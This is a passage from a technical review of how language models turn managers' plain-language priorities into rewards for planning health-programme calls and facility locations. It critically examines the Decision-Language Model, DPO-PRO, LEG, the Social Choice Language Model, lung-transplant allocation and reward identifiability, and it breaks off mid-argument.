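A manager who asks for a slight focus on older mothers hasn't specified a target share or chosen between outcomes. The Decision-Language Model, which Behari and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns a request like this directly into a reward function. Most later work on steering restless bandits with language, including VORTEX, builds on it. It has run only in simulation, and Verma and colleagues mention language-model steering in their history of SAHELI only as follow-up research.

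### From a command to a reward

The system works in a loop with five steps:

1. The language model receives the manager's command, a list of the facts on record about each mother (age, language, education, income, phone owner, preferred time for calls and so on), and instructions for writing a reward as one line of code.
2. It proposes two reward functions.
3. For each one, the software trains a policy in simulation and runs it.
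4. The software works out what fraction of all the good weeks came from each group, such as mothers aged 51 to 60.
5. The language model reads these fractions and picks the reward whose results fit the command best. The winner goes into the prompt as an example, and the loop starts again.

Behari and colleagues ran two rounds, so the language model (Gemini Pro, from 2023) wrote four rewards for each command. They call the last two steps *reflection*. These steps are needed because nobody can tell from the code alone who will end up listening, which also depends on the mothers' transition probabilities.

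One of the commands was "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." The researchers' own reward for this command, which the language model never saw, was

0.1 × s + 2 × s × (mother is in the oldest group)

where *s* is 1 if the mother listened and 0 if she didn't. A week of listening is therefore worth 2.1 for the oldest mothers and 0.1 for everyone else.

### Scores on 16 commands

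Behari and colleagues wrote 16 commands and a "true" reward for each. The simulation used transition probabilities estimated from ARMMAN's records of 7,668 mothers. Each run drew a sample of 48 of them, and there were 200 runs per command. The score compares a policy with two others:

score = (policy's true reward − random policy's) / (best policy's − random policy's)

A policy that calls mothers at random scores 0, and one trained on the true reward scores 1.

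| Reward used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 for listening, the same for every mother | 0.57 |
| Language model, no reflection | 0.87 |
| Language model with reflection | 0.93 |

(The scores for individual commands in the appendix average 0.85 and 0.92 for the last two rows.)

With reflection, the system beat the standard reward on all 16 commands. Reflection raised the score significantly on eight commands and lowered it somewhat on four. The first row shows that a policy can earn more than half the score without any information about the command, because calls that work well in general also help the favoured group. The language model closed about five-sixths of the remaining gap.

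The language model could get the weights right by copying them from its prompt, so it only had to work out the favoured group. The published prompt includes a sample answer for a different command, and this answer gives 0.1 for listening plus 2 for listening by the favoured group. All 16 true rewards use the same two numbers.

The language model didn't always copy. For the command about the oldest mothers, one published attempt valued their listening at 1.67 times that of other mothers before reflection and 1.2 times after. The true reward's ratio is 21, so reflection moved the weights further from the truth. The average score for this command was still 0.99, probably because many different rewards lead to nearly the same calls.

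A published log for the same command shows how weak the evidence in the loop can be. The language model chose its second proposal because the oldest mothers had 31.65% of the good weeks under it, compared with 28.17% under the first. But according to the list of features, that proposal's code favours mothers aged 31 to 50 and leaves out the oldest group. Unless this is a misprint, leaving out the oldest mothers can't have helped them, so the difference was noise.

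### What does the command mean?

Few people would call a ratio of 21 to 1 a slight focus. The language model's 1.2 is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, yet the test treats 21 as correct. Other commands have the same problem:

| Words in the command | Meaning in the true reward | Another reasonable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly focus on" | Listening is worth 21 times as much | A few more calls than before |
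| "low education" | Illiterate | Also women who left school after a few years |
| Likely to work early in the morning and late at night | Prefers calls at 8:30–10:30 am or 12:30–3:30 pm | Prefers calls outside those working hours |
| "technical challenges in reaching the phone" | The phone belongs to her husband or family | Poor reception, or difficulty using a phone |

The "low education" priority had the lowest score after reflection, 0.74. The language model nearly always included illiterate women, but the researchers hadn't intended more than half of the features it used. If those extra features were the next levels of schooling, many managers would prefer the model's version.

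The word "and" is ambiguous too. A focus on "both the youngest and oldest" must mean people in either group, since nobody is in both. But a preference for mothers who want morning calls and are registered at an NGO means mothers who meet both conditions, at least in the true reward. Even when the language model found all the right features, it combined them correctly only 62% to 90% of the time, depending on the command.

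Stronger models have replaced Gemini Pro and should make fewer of these logical mistakes. But they still can't infer what a particular manager means by "slightly" from the command alone. She has to clarify it, for example by looking at the simulated results and asking for more or less. Behari and colleagues likewise expect health experts to monitor the results by group and step in when a command is unclear.

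Examples can also help a language model interpret an instruction. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a study of robots, a person gives an instruction such as "Stay away" and demonstrates a movement. A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration detours around the table, the model rewrites the instruction as "Stay away from the table." A calling programme could similarly ask a manager to correct one week's list of calls, then compare the corrected list with the original.

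### Mothers who are "technically challenged"

The least specific of the 16 commands asked the language model to infer which mothers might have technical trouble reaching the phone and to give them slight preference. The researchers meant mothers whose phone belongs to their husband or family. Only 4% of the features in the language model's first proposals were the intended ones, and this rose to 6% after reflection. The score was still 0.79 without reflection and 0.92 with it.

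In one published attempt, the language model wrote a reward that favoured mothers who were illiterate, used their husband's phone or wanted evening calls. After reflection, it wrote one that favoured mothers who used their husband's phone and had registered through an NGO, ARMMAN or a public health centre. Nearly every mother probably meets the registration condition, so the second reward would in effect depend only on whether she used her husband's phone. Both rewards are better than average, since a third of the features in the first and a quarter of those in the second are right.

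Behari and colleagues suggest that the language model found substitutes correlated with the intended features. That may be true, but another of the 16 commands raises doubts about how they counted features. It clearly asked for a slight preference for women who don't own their phone, and its true reward expresses the same preference. Yet only 11% of the features were right after reflection, while the score was 0.97. This could be because the language model wrote "not the woman's own phone", which selects the same mothers as "husband's or family's phone" but would be a complete miss in a count of matching features.

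These two commands also show how noisy the scores are. The standard reward ignores the command, and the true reward is the same for both commands, so the standard reward should score the same on each, but it scored 0.50 and 0.64. The scores for the language model's rewards vary less, but a high score on one vague command is still weak evidence that the model understood it.

### Does the guarantee hold?

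Behari and colleagues also present a theorem that supports the loop. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, that the language model has already found the right features, and that it can assign a value to each candidate's results. This value must be *monotone*: if every weight in one candidate is at least as far from the true weight as in another, the first candidate can't have a higher value. Under these assumptions, they prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can run a search that finds the best weights on a grid. The number of trials grows in proportion to the number of features and the size of the grid.

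The monotonicity assumption is false for rewards in general. Suppose the true weights for two groups are (1, 1). The weights (10, 10) multiply every reward by ten, so they lead to the same policy as the true weights and have the highest possible value. The weights (1, 5) favour the second group and will usually lead to a worse policy. But each weight in (10, 10) is further from its true value than the matching weight in (1, 5), so monotonicity requires (10, 10) to be no better than (1, 5). Restricting the weights to powers of ten, as the language model often did, doesn't help, because (1, 10) can replace (1, 5) in the argument.

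The search can still succeed when the assumption fails, since it only has to find the right ratio between the weights. But it can also get stuck. It starts with all the weights at the same low value, multiplies one of them by ten for as long as this improves the results, and then moves on to the next. In this invented example, the planner has two calls:

| Group | True weight | Effect of a call on the chance of listening |
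|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 for its only mother |
| B | 10 | 0.1 for each of its two mothers |
| C | 10 | 0.3 for its only mother |

The best choice is to call the mother in C and one in B, for a true reward of 3 + 1 = 4. With equal weights, the planner calls A and C and gets 3.4. Raising A's weight or C's weight alone doesn't change the calls. Raising B's weight alone gives both calls to B, and the reward falls to 2. The search therefore stops at 3.4, although raising the weights of B and C together would have reached 4.

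Even if the assumption held, the theorem would be weak evidence about the real system. It shows that some transformer could carry out this search, not that Gemini Pro does, and the actual loop tries only four rewards.

### Training a small model to write rewards

The Decision-Language Model needs a powerful commercial model and new simulations for every command. A nonprofit with sensitive data may prefer a small model it can run itself. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-3-mini, an open model with fewer than four billion parameters, to write a good reward on the first attempt.

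They started with 190 commands and had a language model write 20 rewards for each. They simulated the resulting policies for 2,100 mothers with 210 calls a week. For each command, they drew 50 pairs of rewards and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times which reward was better, given the code and the results by group. This produced 9,500 labelled pairs without human judgements.

Some pairs were easy to judge. In a published example, the command was to focus on highly educated mothers, and one of the two rewards didn't depend on whether a mother listened. Such a reward makes every Whittle index zero, so the planner has no basis for choosing whom to call. Other pairs must have been close to guesswork. The judge's prompt in the example breaks down results only by age, income and education, which helps little with a command about midday calls.

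The usual way to train on such pairs is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. It makes the model more likely to write the preferred reward and less likely to write the other, relative to its behaviour before this training. Kim and colleagues' version, DPO-PRO, allows for the possibility that the labels are wrong. If *q* is the share of the ten judgements that favoured the first reward, DPO-PRO replaces it during training with the worst value in the range

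q ± √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

where ρ sets the amount of caution. "Worst" means the value that contradicts the model's current preference the most. Suppose seven of the ten judgements favoured the first reward and ρ is 0.1. The square root is about 0.145, so the range is 0.555 to 0.845. If the model already leans towards the first reward, DPO-PRO uses 0.555, and if it leans towards the second, 0.845. The model still learns to prefer the first reward, but less strongly than an ordinary label of 0.7 would make it.

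With a split of six to four, the range is 0.445 to 0.755, which includes 0.5. If the model shifts toward either response, the worst-case value in that range penalizes the shift. The loss is therefore lowest when the model keeps its earlier balance between the two, so it learns nothing from the pair. With ρ at 0.1, DPO-PRO in effect discards every pair on which fewer than seven of the ten judgements agree. With ρ at 0.3, it discards those on which fewer than eight agree.

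If all ten judgements agree, the label doesn't change. This is a weakness because agreement shows only that GPT-4o-mini is consistent, not that it is right, so a mistake it makes every time gets full weight.

Kim and colleagues compared the trained models with the Decision-Language Model, now running on Gemini 2.0. They used the true rewards from the earlier study and also had GPT-4o-mini compare each policy with the one from the preferred reward in the evaluation data. The "noise" columns show results when they deliberately made the training labels less reliable.

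| Method | True reward | True reward, noise added | Comparisons won | Comparisons won, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6,073 | – | 24.8% | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 5,531 | 5,833 | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |

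Kim and colleagues describe DPO-PRO's performance as comparable to the Decision-Language Model's. This is generous, since the Decision-Language Model did better on both measures, with over a third more comparison wins than any version of DPO-PRO. The gap in true reward is smaller, but we can't tell how much it matters without the score of a random or standard policy.

DPO-PRO's main advantage is speed. The Decision-Language Model takes longer as the number of mothers grows because it simulates every candidate reward, while a model trained with DPO-PRO writes a reward in the same time for a population of any size. The simulations for its training data are run only once. A manager should still run one simulation to see the reward's effects before using it.

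### Why did worse labels give better rewards?

Every trained model earned a higher true reward after Kim and colleagues added noise to its labels. They suggest that the original labels were already unreliable and that extra noise kept the models from learning accidental patterns in them.

The formulas suggest a stronger explanation. The paper's noise level replaces *q* with 0.3 + 0.4*q*, so a unanimous label of 1 becomes 0.7 and a label of 0.8 becomes 0.62. The preferred reward stays the same in every pair, but all the labels move closer to 0.5. With ρ at 0.3, even a label of 0.7 has a range that includes 0.5, so the model learns nothing from any pair. Leaving the model exactly as it was after the earlier supervised training then optimizes the training objective.

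This combination of ρ and noise had the highest true reward of all the trained models. Without noise, the true reward rises with each increase in ρ, which also makes the labels count for less. The 9,500 comparisons may therefore have made the model worse overall. Testing the model before it was trained on them would show whether they did, but Kim and colleagues don't report that test.

An earlier workshop paper, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), reports more mixed results. It used a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and set ρ to 0.1. Noise raised DPO-PRO's share of comparisons won from 35.3% to 63.9% but lowered ordinary DPO's from 55% to 45%. With these settings, only pairs on which at least nine of the ten judgements agreed could still affect DPO-PRO's training. Discarding the doubtful pairs may have helped here.

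Both papers also report that DPO-PRO does best under high noise on UltraFeedback, a benchmark of general chat answers. But the noise level is 0.6, which reverses the labels by turning a unanimous 1 into 0.4. A method succeeds at this level by learning as little as possible, which isn't what a health programme needs.

The examples in the papers show that caution can remove some preferences the command didn't ask for, but not always all of them. For a command to prefer both young and elderly mothers, ordinary DPO produced a reward that also favoured low education and low income. DPO-PRO dropped the income term but kept the education term. Kim and colleagues regard education as an indirect sign of youth, but the list of features already includes age.

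A language model's judgements can also be used to fit the reward itself, rather than to train another model to write it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) tests one such method, EARS, in which a language model reads a written objective and labels preferences. In every setting except one in a traffic simulation, the resulting rewards matched the true ones better than rewards the language model wrote directly. However, EARS needs many more calls to the language model. Its written objectives also came from the true rewards, so they were probably clearer than a busy manager's would be.

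### Advice without a reward: health posts in Ethiopia

Ethiopia's Ministry of Health is upgrading some of its basic health posts to offer services such as childbirth care, but it can afford only a few at a time. An algorithm can find the sites that bring the most people within two hours' walk of a facility, but experts also know about terrain, local politics and districts with poor health. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents LEG, a system that uses the experts' advice without turning it into a reward.

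LEG first chooses sites one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most people. A language model then reads the advice and the number of facilities in each district, and may move one or two facilities to other districts. Next, an algorithm finds the best sites within the new district totals. Finally, the language model comments on what changed and what to improve, and this comment goes into the prompt for the next round.

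Two settings between 0 and 1 limit how much coverage can be lost by following the language model's advice. The first, α, is the fraction of facilities that are protected. The second, β, sets a threshold for those facilities. The algorithm overrides the language model's choice of district unless a site there would add at least β times as many people as the best site anywhere.

Trabelsi and colleagues' example has three facilities, with α at 0.25 and β at 0.5, and the language model's proposal places all three in district 1. The best site there would add 4 to coverage, and the best site elsewhere would add 10. Since 4 is less than half of 10, the first facility goes elsewhere, and the other two go to district 1.

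Trabelsi and colleagues prove that the final coverage is always at least 1 − e^(−αβ) of the best possible. With α and β both at 1, this is 63%, the standard guarantee for choosing sites one at a time. With β still at 1, the guarantee falls to 39% when α is 0.5 and to zero when α is 0. They report that their main comparison always met the guarantee, but they ran it with α at 0, so any allocation would have met it.

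The tests used real population and travel data from three regions (Afar, Somali and Benishangul-Gumuz). Allocations based on written comments followed the advice considerably better than those based on numerical feedback, which had slightly higher coverage. In every region, following the advice more closely reduced coverage. Raising α generally increased coverage, as intended. Trabelsi and colleagues argue that the loss of coverage is justified because experts know things the coverage figure leaves out, such as which districts have the worst health.

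That defence doesn't apply to their experiment, because the advice didn't come from experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all 20 sentences of advice, playing four advisers with five sentences each. It also wrote the program that scored how well an allocation followed the advice. The results show that the system can follow written advice, but they don't show that the advice is worth the lost coverage.

The scoring program also weakens the case for avoiding a numerical objective. It takes the number of facilities in each district and returns a score between 0 and 1, so an ordinary search could maximise that score directly, subject to a minimum level of coverage. Some of the advice is already numerical, such as the requirement in the published log for at least three facilities in every zone. A standard optimiser could guarantee this, whereas the language model was still trying to achieve it by moving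 one facility at a time. In the same log, the language model wrongly treated having facilities in 14 districts instead of 12 as a sign of better coverage, which in this study means the number of people within walking distance.

Direct editing is still reasonable for a decision like this one, because the ministry chooses a few sites each year and officials can check every change. ARMMAN's planner has to adjust its decisions each week based on which of several thousand mothers listened, and a reward lets it do this without calling a language model every time.

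In the Ethiopian experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues asked for advice that contradicts itself, as the advice of real advisers often does. The 16 commands for ARMMAN did not have this difficulty. The scoring program in the Ethiopian experiment rates an allocation on each sentence of advice and combines the ratings into one number. If one adviser's priorities conflict with most of the others', the overall score can therefore rise while that adviser gets a worse result on every priority.

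## What happens when priorities conflict or harm groups nobody mentioned?

A programme with 210 calls a week can give one group more calls only by giving another group fewer. If a manager asks for more calls to low-income mothers and to older mothers, the two groups compete with each other and with everyone she didn't mention. Favouring one group also usually lowers total listening, as with VORTEX's bonuses.

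Giving one group more calls often means fewer for people the manager wasn't thinking about. In this invented example, the planner has 100 calls for 1,000 mothers and spreads them evenly within each income group. The manager asks only for more calls to low-income mothers.

| Income | Mothers | Finished school | Calls before | Of these, to mothers who finished school | Calls after | Of these, to mothers who finished school |
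|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 20% | 50 | 10 | 80 | 16 |
| High | 500 | 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40% | 100 | 40 | 100 | 28 |

Mothers who finished school lose 12 of their 40 calls because most of these mothers have high incomes. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) report the same effect in *Balancing Act*, using a simulation based on ARMMAN's data. When they asked the Decision-Language Model to prioritise low-income mothers, highly educated mothers listened less.

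### The Social Choice Language Model

The Decision-Language Model lets a language model pick the winning reward. With two priorities in one command, its picks were erratic. Some strongly favoured one group, and others were worse for both groups than another reward it had already written. Verma and colleagues therefore moved the choice out of the language model. Their Social Choice Language Model borrows from social choice theory, the study of how to combine different people's preferences into one decision. It treats each request in the command as a voter and each reward function as a candidate:

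1. A language model writes 20 candidate rewards, four in each of five rounds.
2. A scorer rates every candidate on each request separately.
3. A *welfare function*, which the user selects, combines each candidate's scores into one number, and the highest number wins.

The main scorer simulates each candidate's policy. For a command about low-income and older mothers, the Decision-Language Model first writes one reward for the low-income request alone and another for the older mothers alone. The scorer then measures how much reward each candidate's policy would earn under each of the two, as a percentage change from the standard policy. Another scorer, which needs less computation, asks a language model to rate each candidate from 1 to 5. Neither scorer can correct a misunderstanding of the request. If the language model takes "older" to mean over 30, candidates that direct more calls to women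 over 30 will score higher.

### Sum, product or minimum?

Suppose two candidates have these scores on two requests:

| Candidate | First request | Second request | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 8 | **16** | **4** |

The sum, or *utilitarian* welfare, picks X. The product (*Nash* welfare) and the minimum (*egalitarian* welfare) pick Y. All three belong to a family called *p-means*. For two scores *a* and *b*, the formula is

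((aᵖ + bᵖ) / 2)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the square root of the product, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. X and Y tie when *p* is ½, so a user who prefers Y has a *p* below ½.

The answer also depends on the units. If the scores on the second request were ten times as large, X would have 9 and 10, and Y would have 4 and 40. The sum would now pick Y and the minimum would pick X, the reverse of before. Only the product would still pick the same candidate, Y. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) makes a similar point about combining results from different times, where a product is the natural choice if the results aren't comparable.

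However, multiplying the scores works only if they are all positive, and a percentage change is negative whenever a group ends up worse off. Two losses of 10% give a product of 100, which is higher than the 25 from two gains of 5%. Dividing each result by the standard policy's, so that a 10% loss becomes 0.9, would solve this without changing which policy has the highest sum or the highest minimum.

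A welfare function can also choose only among the candidate policies it is given. If the only two score (9, 1) and (1, 9), the minimum is 1 either way, although using each policy half the time would give about (5, 5). A planner could aim for the balanced result directly, but not with an ordinary reward. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a non-linear function of each group's total over a whole run doesn't split into separate rewards for each step. It adds the totals so far to the state, so that the planner can account for which group is behind. Killian and colleagues likewise build the minimum or the product across groups into the planner.

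### How much can noisy scores cost?

Simulated scores are noisy, so the system may pick the wrong candidate. Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. They assume that every measured score is between α times the true score and 1/α times the true score, for some α between 0 and 1. Let W be a candidate's welfare calculated from the true scores and W′ its welfare calculated from the measured ones. A p-mean never falls when the scores rise, and multiplying all the scores by α multiplies the p-mean by α. For every candidate, W′ is therefore between αW and W/α. If the system picks C and the best candidate is B, then

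W(C) ≥ α W′(C) ≥ α W′(B) ≥ α² W(B)

The middle step holds because C had the highest measured welfare. The loss is therefore at most a fraction 1 − α² of the best possible welfare, or 19% when α is 0.9. The bound is tight because noise could lower a true welfare of 100 to 90 and raise another of 81 to 90, and the system couldn't distinguish them.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks when the scores are percentage changes. If the simulation measures a true gain of 2% as 1%, α is already down to 0.5 and the possible loss is 75%. If it measures a small gain as a loss, no α works. Scoring by ratios such as 1.02 and 1.01 brings α close to 1, but the guarantee then still allows a loss of 2% of the welfare, which can be the whole benefit of following the command.

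### Who gained in the tests?

Verma and colleagues simulated 2,100 mothers over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week. They tested 12 combined commands, each giving priority to two groups, such as low-income mothers and older mothers, on 15 versions of the problem. They took the chances of a mother listening without a call from ARMMAN's records, but generated the effects of a call artificially because real calls are rare.

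The table shows the average change in good weeks compared with the standard policy, using the simulation scorer.

| Method | Sum of the two groups' changes | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Social Choice Language Model, sum | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Social Choice Language Model, product | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| Social Choice Language Model, minimum | +11.5% | +2.1% |

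Under the Decision-Language Model, one of the two groups the command was meant to help usually lost. The new method avoided this on average. Choosing the minimum, which is supposed to protect the group that does worse, halved the total gain without helping that group. Most of the benefit evidently came from comparing the candidates systematically, and much less from the choice of formula. The method lost most of its advantage when it used the scorer that needs less computation. With that scorer and the sum, the total gain was 8.7%, and the group that did worse lost 6.5%, more than under the Decision-Language Model.

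These results depend on what "low" and "high" mean. The instructions to the language model didn't define them, but the evaluators counted only the most extreme bracket, such as illiterate women for low education and women aged 51 to 60 for high age. Some of these groups are tiny. In one published log, the oldest women and those with the highest incomes each account for little more than 1% of all good weeks, while the lowest income bracket accounts for 15%. A few extra calls can produce a large percentage gain in a tiny group, and the evaluation weights it the same as an equal percentage gain in a large group.

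When the evaluators counted three brackets as low or high, the summed change was negative for every method, including −3.4% for the Social Choice Language Model with the sum and −8.7% for the Decision-Language Model. Using the minimum instead of the sum now did best, at −0.4%, and also gave more protection to the group that did worse. Losses are partly unavoidable under this definition because the three lowest income brackets have about 85% of the good weeks in the log, so a policy can hardly favour them, and because total listening had fallen by about 5%.

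### Measuring harm to other groups

The Social Choice Language Model can treat side effects as further requests. The user adds a clause such as "do not change the distribution for education", and the system scores each candidate by the *earth mover's distance* between the old and new distributions of good weeks. This distance is the share of good weeks that moves between groups, multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose three education levels have 50%, 30% and 20% of the good weeks, and a new policy changes this to 60%, 30% and 10%. Ten percentage points have moved two levels, from the third to the first, so the distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the ten points had come from the second level, the distance would be 0.1.

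Verma and colleagues tested these clauses with the sum on the 12 combined commands and six commands that named a single group.

| Method | Summed change for the named groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| Decision-Language Model, told to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| Social Choice Language Model with clauses against shifts | +15.4% | 0.099 |

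The clauses reduced the shift by two-thirds. Without them, the new method disturbed other groups slightly more than the old one did. Asking the language model in words to avoid side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the gain for the named groups.

Surprisingly, the gain rose from 13.1% to 15.4% when the system had more goals to satisfy. A likely reason is that the system's scores did not match the evaluators' definitions. A reward aimed at one small extreme bracket disturbs the rest of the population less than a reward for several brackets, so the clauses would favour it, and the evaluators measured exactly those extreme brackets.

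The shift clauses may also count for more than users realise. The system rescales shift scores so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0, but by the published formula a 20% gain for a named group scores only 0.2. With equal weights, a candidate with a 2% gain and the smallest shift would beat one with a 20% gain and the largest shift by 1.02 to 0.2. Users can weight the clauses differently, but they would need to know about this difference in scale to choose sensible weights.

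Comparing one characteristic at a time can miss large losses. Suppose mothers are divided by income (low or high) and education (little or much) into four groups, each with 25% of the good weeks. A new policy raises the share to 35% each for low-income mothers with little education and high-income mothers with much education. The other two groups fall to 15% each. Each income group and each education group still has 50%, so the distance is zero for both characteristics, even though two of the four groups have lost two-fifths of their share. The distance also ignores direction, so a shift towards illiterate women counts as much against a policy as an equal shift away from them.

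The Social Choice Language Model lowered total listening by 5.4%. Adding a clause that asks the system to maximise total listening reduced that loss to 3.9%, but it also cut the gain for the named groups from 13.1% to 8.9%.

### Who chooses the welfare function?

In the Social Choice Language Model, the user chooses how to combine scores. Few programme managers have a view on whether to add or multiply them, but they can answer a question like the one about X and Y. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* how to infer *p* from a policymaker's past judgements or from such comparisons. They prove that the number of examples needed stays manageable even when the answers are noisy.

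Another way to favour the worse-off is the *generalised Gini* function, used in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It sorts the scores and gives the lowest one the most weight. In the example, it picks Y if the lower score gets more than 62.5% of the weight. This weight may be easier to explain to a manager than a value of *p*.

All these functions treat the requests equally unless someone adds weights, and *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points out that equal weighting is itself a value judgement. Here, the weight each group gets also depends on how the requests are worded. If a manager asks for priority for low-income mothers, less educated mothers and older mothers, the first two requests cover many of the same women. Those women count twice in the sum, which the manager may not have intended.

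### Letting people choose from simulated results

A manager can also look at what a few policies would do instead of using the formula. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, find a small set of policies that includes a good one for every *p*. Their algorithm starts with a very low *p*, finds the best policy for it and searches for a higher *p* up to which that policy is still good enough. It adds the best policy for the new *p* and repeats the search until *p* reaches 1.

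On ARMMAN's data, a single policy achieved at least 92.4% of the best possible welfare for every *p*, where "best possible" means the best in a fixed collection of policies trained in advance. Two policies raised this to 98.2%, while a policy picked at random achieved 47.9% on average. The staff could therefore compare two or three policies by their effects on each age and education group and avoid much of the argument about *p*. In a simulated disaster-relief problem, one policy achieved only 70.6%, so the choice mattered more.

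The best argument for this approach is that people can recognise a harm they hadn't thought to forbid. A clause against shifts protects only the characteristics that someone lists, but a manager can object whenever she sees a harm, such as calls to one language group falling by half. WHIRL's what-if approval loop relies on the same ability. But five age brackets, seven income brackets and seven levels of education make 245 combinations, and nobody will read them all. The software should show the manager the groups with the largest losses first.

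The US has tried this nationally in allocating lungs for transplant. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a tool that lets policymakers explore trade-offs between efficiency and fairness. According to *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2024), the lung committee chose weights that this kind of analysis had highlighted, and those weights became national policy in March 2023.

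One goal was to help patients with blood type O, who can only receive lungs from type O donors. The committee considered giving blood type more weight, but decided against it because simulations predicted that these patients would gain anyway. But OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) reports that their transplants fell from 308 in the three months before the change to 276 in the three months after. Lung transplants overall rose 15.9% in the same period, according to HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*.

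In the simulation, type O patients could receive lungs of any blood type. The new policy no longer gave priority to patients with the same blood type as the donor, so in reality the share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%. The committee caught the error within months because it had decided in advance to monitor transplants by blood type. In September 2023, type O patients' points for blood type rose from 0.455 to 5 out of 100.

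The correction also had a downside. In *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start, with the same total number of transplants. Over six and a half months, type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants, type A patients nearly 50 fewer, and type B patients about 10 fewer. The estimated number of deaths on the waiting list was the same, about 105, but four or five fewer type O patients would have died and four or five more patients with other blood types, mostly type A.

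Human review therefore works only as well as the simulation that people review. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026) criticises an older national simulator as a black box that outsiders can't easily modify, and offers a replacement with separate parts that users can test and change. Monitoring real results for each group is still necessary, because a committee can't see an error that affects every simulated option.

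### When the experts disagree

One manager with two priorities can decide whether she prefers candidate X or Y. If the priorities come from two managers, each may prefer a different candidate, and their scores have no common unit, so a 9 from one may mean less than a 4 from the other. Zilberstein and colleagues note that averaging people's weights, as they did for heart transplants, requires a common scale for everyone's preferences.

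People can also exploit the formula. A manager can gain influence by exaggerating how much she likes her favourite if the formula uses the sum of the scores, or by giving every other option a very low score if it uses the minimum.

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) avoid the problem of units by using rankings. For each person, they score a policy by the fraction of all possible policies that person would rank below it. A policy might beat 90% of the alternatives in one manager's view and 60% in another's. Multiplying someone's reward by ten doesn't change these percentages, and they make it possible to apply voting methods to policies. But rankings ignore how strongly people feel, so an expert who sees a grave danger to patients has no more say than one with a mild preference.

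Verma and colleagues write that their system could easily handle commands from several users, but they don't test this. They are technically right, because the welfare function works the same way whoever makes the requests. But with several users, the one who picks the function is settling a dispute between colleagues, possibly one in which she has a stake. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several simulated teachers with different preferences, also leaves to future work the question of whether combining their views is legitimate.

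The lung policy later led to this kind of dispute. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*, the transplant network's board voted in November 2025 to move points from biological factors such as blood type and height to travel efficiency. The doctors and transplant recipients on its lung committee unanimously opposed the change because they feared more of the most urgent patients would die waiting. The Lung Transplant Foundation, which campaigns against the change, says it took effect in May 2026 without the usual public comment beforehand. A better simulator could test the committee's prediction about deaths, but people would still have to decide how much extra travel to accept to prevent a death, and whether the board or the committee should make that decision.

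## How much does the feedback leave undetermined about the reward?

Even when everyone agrees on what a policy should do, many different rewards can produce it. These rewards lead to the same calls today but may lead to different ones once the budget or the mothers change. A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited feedback would single it out. The easiest case to study is a complete record of an expert's decisions, which contains far more information than a manager's remark about groups but still doesn't make the reward identifiable.

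### What a complete record leaves open

Like adding a constant, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves an expert's decisions unchanged, if the expert always picks the best option. (With soft selection the multiplier does matter, because larger differences make the choices less random.)

*Potential-based shaping*, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is less obvious. It assigns each state a number, called its potential. Each week, it adds the next state's potential, times the discount, to the planner's reward and subtracts the current state's potential. Over a whole run these terms cancel out, except for the potential of the first state, which no decision can change. The decisions therefore stay the same, although the reward can look completely different.

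In an invented example, a mother's chance of listening next week is 0.7 if she gets a call and 0.4 if she doesn't, whatever she did this week, and the discount factor is 0.99.

| This week | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| She listens and gets a call | 1 | 0.297 |
| She listens and gets no call | 1 | 0 |
| She doesn't listen and gets a call | 0 | 0.297 |
| She doesn't listen and gets no call | 0 | 0 |

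The first reward function rewards listening, and the second rewards calls but not listening. Giving the listening state a potential of 1 and subtracting a constant turns the first into the second. Her Whittle index is 0.297 under both, so no record of the calls she received could show whether the goal was to get her to listen or just to phone her.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much remains open when the expert chooses with some randomness and picks better actions more often. Let π(a | s) be the observed chance of action *a* in state *s*, and choose any value *v* for each state. They prove that exactly one reward explains the policy and gives the states those values:

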